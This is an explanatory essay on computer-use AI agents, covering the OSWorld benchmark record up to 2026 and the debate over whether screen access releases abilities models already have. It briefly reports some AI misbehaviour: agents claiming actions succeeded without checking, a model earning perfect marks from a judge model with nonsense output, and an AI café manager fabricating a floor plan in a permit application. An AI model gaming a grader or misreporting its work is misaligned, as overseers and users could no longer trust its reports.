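# Computer-use agents as a test of whether interface access releases general capability

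## How a computer-use agent works, and what it has scored since 2024

A computer-use agent is an AI model that operates ordinary software roughly as an office worker does. It looks at a screen, sends back mouse clicks, keystrokes or commands, and repeats this until it finishes the task or runs out of turns. The underlying model is usually a large language model, which is trained on vast amounts of text and images and can only produce text by itself. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, opened an agent of this kind to public testing in October 2024. OpenAI released one called Operator in January 2025.

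Much office work happens in programs with windows, buttons and menus (a graphical interface, or GUI), and many of those programs have no other practical means of access. By 2024 language models could write working code and do well on professional exams, but they couldn't file an expense form. Some forecasters thought the models mostly lacked access, and that with a screen and a mouse they would have most of the abilities office work requires. Others expected this access to reveal deeper problems with seeing, planning, noticing mistakes and completing long tasks. Scores on the best-known test have since risen from about 12% to about 90%. How far that settles the disagreement depends on what the agents do at each turn and what the test measures.

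### The loop

The model operates the computer through a harness, the software that takes screenshots, carries out the model's actions and records what has happened so far. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the manual for developers who build on Claude, describes the cycle. The harness sends the model an instruction and a screenshot. The model reasons about what to do next and replies with an action and its details, such as a left click with a pair of pixel coordinates, a string to type, or a key combination like Ctrl+S. The harness performs that action, usually on a virtual machine (a simulated computer that can't damage the real one), and returns the result, after which the model receives a new view of the screen. The loop ends when the model replies without requesting an action, or when it reaches a limit on the number of turns.

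Suppose a sales spreadsheet is open in LibreOffice Calc, a free alternative to Excel, and the task is to put 4150 in cell C7 and save the file. The model finds column C and row 7 in the screenshot and outputs a click at, say, 412 pixels from the left edge and 366 from the top. The harness clicks there and returns "OK", which confirms only that the click took place. If the model misjudged the height of the rows, it may have selected C8 instead. A careful agent therefore takes a new screenshot and checks the small box at the upper left, where Calc displays the address of the selected cell. If the box shows C7, the agent types 4150, presses Return and then presses Ctrl+S.

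The task may not be finished when the agent presses Ctrl+S. If the file is in Excel's format, Calc can open a dialog box with a choice of formats, and it doesn't save the file until the user picks one. An agent that stopped at Ctrl+S would report success even though the file was unsaved. To finish, the agent has to take another screenshot to see the dialog, click a format to close it, and take a last screenshot to confirm the result. The whole task takes the agent eight or nine actions, while a person can do it in a few seconds.

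In current harnesses, Claude can return a short batch of actions in one reply, such as a click, some typing and a screenshot. If one action fails, the harness skips the rest and reports where it stopped. Claude can also zoom in on a region to read small text. But Anthropic still warns in the manual that Claude sometimes acts as if its actions had succeeded without checking, and suggests telling it to inspect a screenshot after every step. The model sees nothing between screenshots, so it misses a notification that appears and disappears between two of them. Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model*, which accompanied the 2024 release, compares this to a flipbook.

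*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang et al., 2024) models the agent's interaction with the computer as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of acting on incomplete information. The process consists of a set of states S (everything about the computer, including files and hidden windows), a set of observations O, a set of actions A, a transition function T: S × A → S that gives the next state, and a reward function R: S × A → [0, 1] that grades the outcome. It is partially observable because at each step t the model picks its action from the observation o_t and whatever history the harness keeps, not from the true state s_t. In the spreadsheet example, s_t includes whether the file has been saved to disk, but o_t may not show it.

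### What the model gets to see and use

Observations and actions come in several forms, and a score means little without knowing which one the agent had.

With only screenshots, the model sees the same picture a person does and has to estimate the position of everything it clicks. An accessibility tree is a text listing of the elements on the screen, which operating systems produce for screen readers. Xie and colleagues trimmed each tree to every element's type, name, text, position and size, but still needed room for about 6,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read) to fit 90% of single observations. The tree contains coordinates, so the model can copy a position instead of estimating it. Some programs, however, supply a poor tree or none. Xie and colleagues also tried a hybrid called Set-of-Mark, in which the harness draws numbered boxes on the screenshot and the model names a number.

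On web pages, an agent can also read the HTML from which the browser draws the page. Anthropic offers a separate browser tool that reads and acts on the page itself, and recommends it for tasks done entirely in the browser.

Code tools change the job most, because they let a model run programs and edit files directly. With them, the spreadsheet task takes a few lines of Python that open the file, set C7 and save it, so the model can't misjudge a row and has no dialog box to deal with. In practice, a model without code tools may still be able to run code by opening a terminal window on the screen. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found runs in which Claude Sonnet 4 installed Python packages for handling spreadsheets even though its harness had no code tools.

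### Two ways to count success

Strict completion is the share of tasks in which the agent met every requirement. A partial score is the average share of a task's checkpoints that the agent met. The two can differ much more on long tasks than on two-step ones. If an agent attempts ten tasks with 27 equally weighted checkpoints each and misses exactly one checkpoint in every task, its partial score is 96% and its strict completion is zero. Epoch AI puts the average at about 27 weighted checkpoints per task in OSWorld 2.0, a June 2026 successor to the test described next. Its workflows take people a median of about 1.6 hours.

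### OSWorld

Xie and colleagues introduced OSWorld in April 2024. Its 369 tasks run on Ubuntu, a version of Linux, and use Chrome, the Thunderbird mail program, the LibreOffice suite, the image editor GIMP, the code editor VS Code, the VLC media player and the system's own utilities. Of the tasks, 268 use a single application and 101 use several. Thirty of the 369 are deliberately impossible because they involve a feature that doesn't exist, and the agent passes them by declaring them infeasible.

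Each task begins from a prepared state, with the right files in place and the right windows open, sometimes in the middle of a job. When the agent stops, a script extracts the relevant evidence, such as the saved spreadsheet, the browser's cookies or the text in a window, and compares it with what the task required. Xie and colleagues wrote 134 different functions for these checks. They cover only the final state, so an agent can take any route. The score is close to a strict completion rate, although some checkers award a fraction for a partly correct outcome.

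The human baseline comes from computer science students who had basic computer skills but hadn't seen the tasks or used the software before. They completed 72.36% of the tasks, with a median time of just under two minutes. On tasks that took people more than three minutes, their success rate fell to about 50%. Because these were first attempts by novices, someone who edits images in GIMP for a living would presumably do better on the GIMP tasks.

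The test then became less reliable as websites changed their layouts, blocked the test machines as robots, or removed features that tasks depended on. Some checkers also rejected correct answers. One task about the background of VS Code counted as impossible until a model solved it by installing an extension. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (July 2025) describes how the test's maintainers at the University of Hong Kong repaired it. About ten people spent two months fixing some 300 reported problems, mostly by changing the checkers and leaving the tasks alone. They also moved the runs to a common cloud platform and began running other people's agents themselves, because teams had been altering their own copies of the test, which made the scores no longer comparable.

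Epoch AI reviewed every task in the repaired version and found that most take fewer than ten clicks or keystrokes. About 15% need only a terminal, and in another 30% a script can replace much of the clicking. About 10% still had serious errors. In one, a car-rental search failed unless the agent chose noon as the pick-up time, which the instruction never mentioned. In another, any reduction in a spreadsheet's zoom level counted as success, even to an unreadable 10%. XLANG Lab also changed roughly a tenth of the instructions after the July release. A rise of a few points in scores between two dates may therefore come from better clicking, better scripting, better guesses about vague instructions, or a repaired checker.

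### The record

The table gives the main dated results. "Original" and "Verified" refer to the test before and after the July 2025 repair. Most of the verified figures come from Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, a copy of the maintainers' official results last updated on 7 August 2026. Anthropic's first figures come from its *Model Card Addendum*, and Operator's come from OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025). OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on 5 March 2026, and its figure comes from the website Future Humanism (2026), which reported it the next day.

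| Date | System | Access and step limit | Score | Test | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apr 2024 | GPT-4 | Accessibility tree, 15 steps | 12.2% | Original | Xie and colleagues |
| Oct 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Screenshots, 15 steps | 14.9% | Original | Anthropic |
| Oct 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Screenshots, 50 steps | 22.0% | Original | Anthropic |
| Jan 2025 | Operator's model | Screenshots | 38.1% | Original | OpenAI |
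| Jul 2025 | Operator's model, re-run | Screenshots, 50 steps | 31.3% | Verified | Yutori |
| Oct 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Screenshots, 100 steps | 62.9% | Verified | Yutori |
| Dec 2025 | Agent S3 with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 | Code actions, 100 steps, ten attempts per task | 72.6% | Verified | Yutori |
| Mar 2026 | GPT-5.4 | Screenshots, mouse and keyboard | 75% | Verified, maker's figure | Future Humanism |
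| Jul 2026 | Intelligence-Indeed Agent | Code actions, 100 steps | 90.2% | Verified | Yutori |
| Aug 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Screenshots, 100 steps | 83.4% | Verified | Yutori |
| Aug 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Screenshots, 100 steps | 86.0% | Verified | Yutori |

ChatGPT agent, into which OpenAI folded Operator in July 2025, has no entry on the leaderboard's list of models.

The table includes different kinds of system. XLANG Lab's project page, *OSWorld*, distinguishes general models, which can do much besides use a computer, from specialised models, which are trained only for computer use, and agentic frameworks, which combine models in a fixed workflow. Commonly, one model in a framework plans and another finds where to click. Intelligence-Indeed Agent and Agent S3 are frameworks, and both had code actions. Claude Fable 5 is a general model that had neither code tools nor an accessibility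 tree, so its 86.0% is a better measure of what a single model can do at a screen than the 90.2% above it.

The two Operator rows show why scores should be compared with caution. OpenAI measured 38.1%. Six months later, XLANG Lab used its own harness to test the version that OpenAI sells to developers and got 31.3% with 50 steps and 30.5% with 100, even though the tasks had supposedly become fairer. No published source establishes what caused the seven-point difference, but a score clearly depends on both the model and its harness.

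Step limits affect scores about as much. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.9% with 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, improved from 27.1% with 15 steps to 35.8% with 50, but did not improve further with 100 (35.6%). The difference between a 15-step result from 2024 and a 100-step result from 2026 therefore reflects both a better model and a higher step limit.

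The cleanest series of scores compares one company's models on the same leaderboard, using only screenshots and a limit of 100 steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 35.6%, Claude Sonnet 4 41.4%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 62.9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 72.1% and Claude Fable 5 86.0%. Across these models, which span February 2025 to June 2026, the score more than doubled with the same interface. Even allowing for Epoch AI's complaint about shifting instructions, that increase is very hard to dismiss as an artefact.

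Small gaps between scores are harder to interpret. Anthropic reported a 95% confidence interval of 11.3% to 18.5% for its 14.9% score in 2024. The same calculation gives Fable 5's 86.0% a margin of about 3.6 points on either side, and that score, like most on the leaderboard, comes from a single run. Fable 5's lead over Opus 5 is smaller than that margin, although the comparison is somewhat more precise than the intervals suggest because both models faced the same tasks. If about a tenth of the tasks are still broken, a system at 90% has little room to improve its score.

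The human score of 72.4% also needs careful reading, because the students who set it took the original test and XLANG Lab carried their figure over to the repaired one. Faulty tasks that the lab has since fixed probably caused some of their failures, so people might well score higher today. This matters for GPT-5.4's 75%, which drew attention as the first score by a general model above the human figure. It matters less by August 2026, when the lead is 14 points or more, because faulty checkers are unlikely to account for a gap that large.

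Newer systems have appeared since the leaderboard's August update. The tracking site Steel.dev lists 86.1% for Qwen3.8-Max, a figure taken from Alibaba's launch table. On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it describes in *GPT-6 Astra* as the state of the art in computer use. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters that it navigates web pages "often at superhuman speed" (Fortune, 2026).

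### What the early failures were failures of

In 2024 the agents failed nearly nine tasks in ten, and the failures look different depending on which ones are in view.

Xie and colleagues examined 550 failed runs and found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of them. Often the agent had written a sensible plan in the comments of its code and then clicked in the wrong place. These errors led to others, such as clicking the same spot repeatedly or opening a window by accident and being unable to get back. Claude 3 Opus did worse than GPT-4V, although it matched or beat GPT-4 on many ordinary benchmarks. Xie and colleagues again judged the general plans satisfactory and the execution poor. For example, Claude 3 Opus mistook column B of a spreadsheet for column C.

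But the best score in that study, 12.24%, went to GPT-4 using the accessibility tree, which gives the position of every listed element as text. GPT-4 didn't have to judge distances by eye, and it still failed about 88% of the tasks. Adding the tree to GPT-4V's screenshots more than doubled its score, from 5.26% to 12.17%, but left it far below the human 72%. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the tree made no real difference (5.40% without it, 5.10% with it). Some failures had little to do with aim. Asked to reduce an image's brightness in GIMP, the agent didn't know which menu held the control and tried menus at random until it ran out of steps.

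OpenAI's small trials of Operator in January 2025 are just as mixed. The agent built a shopping list in a to-do application in all ten attempts, but completed a formatting job in an unfamiliar HTML editor in only four of ten. On a venue-booking site, it succeeded three times out of ten with a plain request and eight out of ten when the request spelled out the hours and pointed to the filters. The hint raised the score without any retraining, so in some sense the model already had the ability, although a person would not have needed the hint.

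A failed run from those years, such as one that ended with 4150 in C8, could have several causes. The model may have chosen the right action but clicked twenty pixels off target. It may have had no workable model of how the program behaves, or it may have missed the target and failed to check the result. Forecasters who expected access to release ability that the models already had were in effect assuming that most failures had the first cause.

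## The case that access releases ability the model already has

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of this argument in June 2024, four months before Anthropic let the public try computer use with Claude. In *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he called it "strikingly plausible" that AI models would be able to do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. He expected more computing power and more efficient training to produce better models, and the rest of the progress to come from "unhobbling", which means removing limits that keep a model from using ability it already has.

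One of Aschenbrenner's examples was mathematics. Early chatbots had to answer hard problems at once. The same models solved many more problems when people prompted them to write out their working. Aschenbrenner thought this could help as much as using more than ten times the compute in training.

He also cited results from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. On METR's agent tasks, GPT-4 scored 5% in its raw form, 20% in the version OpenAI first released, and nearly 40% after developers improved its later training, its tools and the software around it. All three figures come from the same base model, so a lot of ability was clearly there to bring out. But the later training contributed to the rise, and the figures don't separate its effect from that of the tools.

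### From chatbot to remote worker

Aschenbrenner believed that GPT-4 already had the raw intelligence to do a decent share of many people's jobs. He thought it mostly lacked the background, time and computer that a company gives a new employee.

The background would come from long context, which lets the model take in a large amount of text at once. He compared GPT-4 to a clever new hire who arrived five minutes ago and hasn't read a single company document. With enough context, a company could show the model its documents, message history and code.

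A language model's thinking time can be measured in tokens. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner estimated that GPT-4 could reason coherently for hundreds of tokens, or a few minutes of human thought at about 100 tokens a minute. By the same measure, a model that could reason coherently for millions of tokens could do the equivalent of several months' work.

He thought access to a computer was the most straightforward step. Developers had been giving models one tool at a time, such as a web browser or a way to run code. He expected them to move past this "in one fell swoop" by letting a model use a computer as a person does. The model could then join Zoom calls, send emails, read shared documents and run the company's own software. He added that this access would be fully useful on long projects only if the model also had more time to think.

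The result would be a "drop-in remote worker", an agent that a company could hire like an employee who works from home. Aschenbrenner thought companies might take so long to rebuild their workflows around limited AI models that the remote worker would arrive first. Because it would fit into existing workflows, he thought much of the economic value could then come in a sudden jump.

### What the argument assumes

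The argument depends on the model already having the relevant knowledge, which it probably does much of the time. Software manuals, help pages and forum answers are on the internet, and a 2024 chatbot could usually explain how to make a pivot table.

In November 2024, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared a strong pretrained model, one that has finished the long first stage of training, to a rocket in low Earth orbit. Such a rocket is said to be halfway to anywhere, because escaping the Earth's gravity takes so much of the effort. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, he explains that Claude could already analyse images, and that Anthropic only had to train it to respond to a screenshot with a place to click or keys to press.

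The model doesn't always have the knowledge it needs, though. The 2024 agent that tried GIMP's menus at random didn't know where to find the brightness control, and more precise mouse control wouldn't have helped it find out.

A second assumption is that a screen, mouse and keyboard are enough to reach most software. Many programs have no API (a way for other programs to send them commands), but nearly all office software has an on-screen interface for people. OpenAI therefore called the screen a "universal interface" when it released Operator in January 2025. It hoped to reach the "long tail" of software, the many programs that each have too few users to justify a custom connection.

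OpenAI's early results on websites gave some support to the idea that access releases existing ability. On WebVoyager, a test of mostly simple tasks on live sites, Operator's model scored 87.0%, level with the best agent designed for web browsing. On the harder WebArena, which uses imitations of shops and other sites, it scored 58.1%, compared with 57.1% for the best web-browsing agent and 78.2% for people. The agents ran on different models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the interface, but it does show a general agent with a mouse and keyboard matching agents designed for the web.

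If both assumptions hold, one interface can replace many custom connections. A company with 50 programs might otherwise need 50 connections, and would have to repair them whenever the programs changed. Anthropic described its 2024 release as letting the model fit the tools, whereas developers had previously made tools to fit the model. Amodei made a more modest claim. He granted that a model could in theory do the same things through an API, but said the screen mattered because many people can't work with APIs or need a long time to set them up.

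### The calculator and the text editor

Some early evidence came from Claude's training. Anthropic trained Claude to use a computer on just a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, without internet access, and was surprised by how quickly the skill generalised. Claude also corrected itself and tried again when it met an obstacle.

Practice on a calculator can't teach a model what belongs in an expense form. If that practice still helps the model fill one in, it must have taught something more general, such as how to turn an intention into a click, and the knowledge of expense forms must have come from earlier training. This is what one would expect if the model already had the ability.

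It's hard to tell how strong the pattern was, because Anthropic's announcement gave no count of training examples and no comparison between programs Claude had practised on and programs that were new to it. The work also took a great deal of trial and error, and Anthropic said that training Claude to count pixels accurately was critical. OpenAI attributed its own agent's poor results in an HTML editor partly to a lack of practice with similar interfaces during training. If the model had lacked only access, it should have coped better with an unfamiliar editor.

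Anthropic relied on this argument when it judged whether computer use was safe to release. It reasoned that computer use mainly helps a model apply "existing cognitive skills" and does little to increase them, so it worried mainly about present-day harms such as fraud. It also tested for more serious threats and found no need for stricter safeguards. But those tests were for catastrophic risks, and a model could have become much better at office work without changing the results.

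### The first scores, and the reply to them

Claude failed about 85% of OSWorld's tasks in October 2024, though the first agents should have done well if access was all they lacked. While Anthropic was recording its launch demonstrations, Claude accidentally stopped a long screen recording and lost all the footage. In another session, it stopped working on a coding task and looked through photos of Yellowstone National Park.

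The access was still poor, which partly answers this objection. Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) acknowledged that Claude had trouble with scrolling, dragging and zooming, which people do effortlessly. Claude also scored better with a higher step limit, which suggests that the lower limit had hidden some ability. But even with the extra steps, it failed 78% of the tasks, so poor access explains only a small part of the problem.

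Amodei replied mainly by pointing to the rate of improvement. He told Lex Fridman that earlier models had managed about 6% and that computer use was on the same curve as SWE-bench, a test in which models fix real software problems. On a version of that test, the upgrade to Claude 3.5 Sonnet had just raised its score from 33.4% to 49.0%. He wanted computer use to reach a human level of 80% or 90% and guessed that models would be very reliable at it within a year.

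A year later, Claude was still well short of that level on the repaired test, and it didn't pass 80% until 2026. Amodei correctly predicted the improvement but expected it sooner.

Asked whether computer use would need special methods, he said he expected the training techniques behind the current model to keep working at larger scale. But if a model can do something only after another year and a half of development, it's no longer obvious that the 2024 model already had the ability and merely couldn't use it.

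### Access alone, or access plus training

The argument has a narrow and a broad version. In the narrow version, a model that can already reason and write needs only access to a screen and a mouse to do most office work. In the broad version, it also needs further training and better tools, such as a longer memory, but the pretrained model already has most of the ability.

None of the best-known advocates claims that access alone, without further training, releases a model's existing abilities. Amodei came closest in 2024, when he said that computer use took "not all that much additional training" and that it "opens the aperture" for abilities the model already has, though Anthropic still had to train Claude to click.

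Aschenbrenner made the broad claim. He thought the remote worker would probably need a somewhat better base model than GPT-4, though perhaps not much better. It might also need "a small amount of RL" (reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward) to learn to plan and correct its errors. In a footnote he went further and wrote that long projects would require "a new kind of training", because the internet contains hardly any records of a person's complete reasoning over a month of work. He also allowed that unhobbling might fall short and produce expert chatbots instead of coworkers. OpenAI's position in 2025 was also broad, because it credited Operator's abilities to reinforcement learning on top of an existing model's vision.

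By early 2026 Amodei was defending the broad claim too. In *Dario Amodei*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised the objection, loosely based on the views of the computer scientist Richard Sutton, that a system able to learn as people do wouldn't need custom-made practice environments to master Excel or a web browser. Amodei answered that such practice is meant to build ability that generalises, not to cover every program. GPT-1, trained on a narrow range of literary text, had generalised badly, and GPT-2 did much better after training on a broad sample of the internet. He expected practice on a wide range of tasks to have the same effect. This gives training a far larger role than he had given it in 2024, because the practice now helps to make the ability general.

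Patel also described a case where access isn't the problem. He had built tools for text-only jobs, such as finding the best clips in a transcript. He rated the models' work about seven out of ten, but said he couldn't coach them to improve as he would an employee, so he still hired people.

Amodei expected access to help with some of this, because a future model with general control of a screen could watch Patel's earlier interviews, read the audience's reactions, study past edits and question his staff. In Aschenbrenner's terms, the computer would then supply the background as well. That may work for a video editor who has to learn a client's taste, but it is less convincing for the transcripts, where the model already had the text and still did a middling job.

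### GPT-6 Astra and the "AGI era"

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it linked this argument to a claim about AGI. Greg Brockman ended the briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era." *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) quotes his complaint that the industry had been "bottlenecked" by people painstakingly writing connectors to tools that humans can already use. Brockman also said that in the company's earliest days its researchers had discussed an agent that works with pixels, a keyboard and a mouse.

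OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Computer use matters a great deal under that definition, because a model that reasons very well but can't operate an accounting system can't do most office jobs. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, reports that Brockman thought AGI had arrived gradually and considered it reasonable to call Astra the first AGI. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), Brockman believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified.

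The demonstrations fit the idea of a single general interface. OpenAI says that Astra can lay out a circuit board in KiCad, build a 3D city in Unity and fill in a draft tax return. In *GPT-6 Astra: The next generation in intelligence for work*, OpenAI told businesses that the model could work in their existing applications from the first day, even those without an API. OpenAI also launched plugins for Oracle Analytics, Power BI and two other products in that announcement, so custom connections haven't disappeared, though these plugins use the model's ability to operate a browser.

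Astra does not support the narrow claim. OpenAI built it with its largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 GPUs (the chips that train AI models), and credits its abilities to both pretraining and reinforcement learning on increasingly long tasks. On its launch page, OpenAI also mentions "targeted training for professional environments".

The broad claim fits these facts, perhaps too easily. Any successful agent will seem to confirm it unless the claim's advocates limit how much further training they allow. Aschenbrenner did suggest a limit of a small amount of reinforcement learning and a base model not much better than GPT-4. Astra's training went far beyond that. Less training might have been enough, but Astra's success can't show this.

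## The case that the model itself lacks what the work needs

Sceptics of the access argument think that a screen and a mouse give a model another way to get information and act, but don't otherwise change it. They expect a model that loses track of its task, skips checks or misses its own mistakes to do the same when it uses a computer, where it can also act on those mistakes, for example by sending an email that contains one.

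Trent Kannegieter made this case in *AI Timelines and National Security*, published in August 2024 in Lawfare, which covers law and national security. Aschenbrenner had suggested that tools could unlock ability the models already had. Kannegieter (2024) replied that tools wouldn't make a model better at judging which tool to use, when to use it, or which of its findings were true. He made the same objection to prompting a model to work step by step, since it still has to choose the right subquestions and answer each one correctly. He thought a research agent that even occasionally made things up and then built on them would soon be useless.

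Also in 2024, a reader of *Situational Awareness* objected on a forum that the gap between chatbot and agent looked large and hard to close. Models could already take in long documents, but the reader had found this less helpful than expected because the models had poor working memory and lost track of what they were doing as they wrote. The reader thought the unsolved part of Aschenbrenner's plan was keeping a model on track through longer thinking, and that full access to a computer would be of little use until someone solved it.

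### The weakest ability sets the ceiling

Neither critic wrote the argument out formally, but it comes to something like this:

1. Office tasks need several abilities in sequence, such as reading the screen, planning, remembering the goal and checking the result.
2. An agent can't complete such tasks more often than its weakest ability allows.
3. Interface access supplies none of these abilities.

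If all this is right, a model with one serious weakness will do badly at office work however good its access is.

The claim about the weakest ability follows from arithmetic. In the earlier spreadsheet task, a dialog box can stop the file from saving. An agent that plans correctly 95% of the time but notices the dialog only 30% of the time will save at most 30% of the files where the dialog appears, even if its planning improves.

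Small weaknesses also add up over a long task. If each action has an independent probability p of being right, and any mistake ruins the task, an agent completes a task of n actions with probability pⁿ. With p = 0.99, it completes 90% of ten-action tasks but only 5% of 300-action tasks. With p = 0.999, it completes 74% of the 300-action tasks. An agent can therefore do well on OSWorld, where most tasks take fewer than ten clicks or keystrokes, and still fail at nearly every long task.

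Real mistakes are often repairable, which is why sceptics emphasise checking. If the agent catches and repairs a share r of its mistakes, its effective error rate per action falls to (1 − p)(1 − r). With p = 0.99, repairing nine mistakes in ten raises the success rate on the 300-action task to 74%, the same as making a tenth as many mistakes and repairing none.

Few people dispute that office tasks need several abilities, although an agent can sometimes work around a weak one, for instance by writing a script when it clicks badly. The disagreement is over whether access to a computer can supply any of the missing abilities, which is an empirical question. The sceptics' view that it can't isn't obviously right, because a computer gives an agent error messages when a command fails, old files that show how the company does things, and somewhere to keep notes. An agent gains some memory this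 way only if it rereads its notes.

The argument also does not establish which ability was weakest. If it was clicking, as the many misplaced clicks of 2024 suggest, more precise control might have helped a lot.

### A mouse without a language model

OpenAI tested something close to interface access alone years before it had a capable language model. For its Universe project, cofounder Andrej Karpathy worked on an agent that used a keyboard and mouse to operate web pages. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (October 2025), he said the attempt came far too early. An agent that starts from nothing and clicks at random almost never earns a reward, so it has almost nothing to learn from.

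Universe shows that an interface is useless to a model without enough ability. But it gives less support to the sceptics' view of later models, because Karpathy thought Universe's agents lacked what a network learns from pretraining on language, and by 2024 the models had that.

He was still dissatisfied in 2025, when he told the Dwarkesh Podcast that agents "just don't work" if the standard is an employee or intern someone would hire. In his view, they weren't intelligent enough, dealt poorly with anything besides text, couldn't use a computer and didn't remember what people told them. He thought fixing all this would take about a decade.

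Part of that estimate came from self-driving cars. Karpathy had taken a perfect demonstration ride around 2014 and then spent five years working on the problem at Tesla. He described the work as a "march of nines", in which a good demonstration reaches only the first nine, or 90% reliability, and getting from there to 99% takes about as much effort as getting from 99% to 99.9%.

### Late feedback and little practice

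In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) bet against a forecast by two Anthropic researchers, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken. They had told him that by the end of 2026 a user should be able to tell an agent to do their taxes. The agent would search through emails and orders, write to people for missing invoices, ask about doubtful expenses and submit the form. Patel's objection was mostly about training.

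He pointed out that reinforcement learning requires a graded result, and that an agent might work for two hours before producing one. Each attempt also takes more compute to process with screenshots than it would with text.

Karpathy also complained that a model learns little from each attempt. In the simplest form of this training, the model receives one score at the end, and training makes every action in a successful attempt more likely. He compared this to sucking supervision through a straw. Suppose an agent selects C8 by mistake, notices, corrects itself and saves the file. It gets full marks, and training reinforces the wrong click along with the rest. Another agent does everything right until it misses the save dialog, and training discourages all its correct clicks. Such accidents should average out over many attempts, but that takes a lot of computing time when each attempt lasts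 two hours.

Scoring each step would help, but developers often need another language model to do the scoring, and the model in training learns to produce wrong answers that the scorer accepts. Karpathy told the Dwarkesh Podcast about a model that got perfect marks for maths solutions that trailed off into "dhdhdhdh". The judge model hadn't been trained on such nonsense and rated it as correct. This is probably less of a problem for computer use than for maths proofs or essays, because a plain script can check halfway through a task whether a file exists or a cell holds the right number, though it can't easily check whether an email to a supplier was tactful.

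Patel also thought computer-use agents had too little training data, because there was no collection of recorded computer use comparable to the internet's supply of text. He expected the research to take time, since even the apparently simple method behind OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, had arrived well over a year after GPT-4.

Patel hedged on the data, writing that text might already have taught models a good deal about how interfaces work, and that models might be able to code their own toy programs to practise on. Amodei held a similar view, but Patel expected such knowledge to take a model less far than Amodei did.

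### Learning on the job

Patel thinks people are useful mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and keep making small improvements. Even an agent that could use any program would lack these abilities, which he considers more important than operating software. A model starts each session where it started the last one, apart from any notes it receives. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next student written instructions.

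Patel's example from practice was Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which summarizes a long session when it runs short of space. He found that it would often undo an improvement he had worked hard with it to find, because the summary left out the reason for the change.

Amodei answered, in his February 2026 interview with the Dwarkesh Podcast, that programming agents had become very useful without learning on the job. A new programmer may need six months to understand a company's code, while a model can read it at the start of a task. He estimated that a model can read about a million tokens, which would take a person days or weeks.

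Patel replied that code is a special case because it is a written record of much of what a programmer needs to know, and few other jobs keep such a record. Karpathy had noticed a similar difference in tools, since programmers can already see exactly which lines an agent has changed, but nobody had built an equivalent for slides. Success in programming therefore does not imply success in office work generally.

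### How the forecasts have fared

Karpathy's remarks became outdated fastest. In November 2025 he still wrote about 80% of his code by hand, and in December he left about 80% of it to agents, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*. In February he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since", in a post quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog. He attributed the change to better models, which had more long-term coherence and tenacity. The headline of Ma (2026), *OpenAI cofounder says he hasn’t written a line of code in months*, indicates that by March he had stopped writing code himself.

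That reversal was about programming, whereas his forecast of a decade was for something like a general employee. The faults he still listed in January are also much like those in the sceptics' case. The Decoder reports that he found agents made wrong assumptions, built on them without checking, and didn't ask for clarification when confused. In April he attributed the progress in programming partly to its tests, which pass or fail automatically and so make training easier, and partly to the commercial value of the work.

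Patel gave even odds that by 2028 an agent could do a week of work on a small business's taxes, and he expected impressive demonstrations before then. He compared computer use in June 2025 to the era of GPT-2, a 2019 model that could barely write a coherent paragraph. If his essay is read as a forecast about short tasks, it was too pessimistic, since Claude's score on the repaired OSWorld more than doubled over the next year. OpenAI's September 2026 demonstration of a draft tax return covers the form-filling but leaves out most of the chasing of receipts and invoices, so it doesn't settle his forecast or the Anthropic researchers' forecast for the end of 2026.

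Kannegieter's general claims have held up worst. He wrote that language models can't reason, and cited GPT-4's failures at arithmetic with five-digit numbers and a best model score of 43% on a set of abstract puzzles where people averaged 84%. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a famous conjecture in geometry. The podcaster Rob Wiblin notes in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that it was a general language model that worked by writing out its reasoning, without mathematical software. It would have had to reason and pick its own subquestions to do this.

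His narrower point about tools holds up better, since nobody has shown that tools alone made models more discerning. Models also still make things up. Wiblin describes a café in Stockholm that the company Andon Labs had put under an AI manager by mid-2026. When the agent applied for permission to put tables outside, it made up the floor plan.

The forum reader conceded one point within months. After OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, the reader added that more thinking time did seem to produce better reasoning.

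### Delays or limits

A defender of the access view can accept nearly all of these deficits but deny that they will matter for long. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued roughly this in a comment on the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) essay. He agreed that models were worse than people at judging their own work and learned less from each attempt, but he considered these differences of degree and thought models were improving at both. He also doubted that learning on the job was the main obstacle for most useful tasks. He thought agents in 2025 more often failed because they were bad at being agents or were confused.

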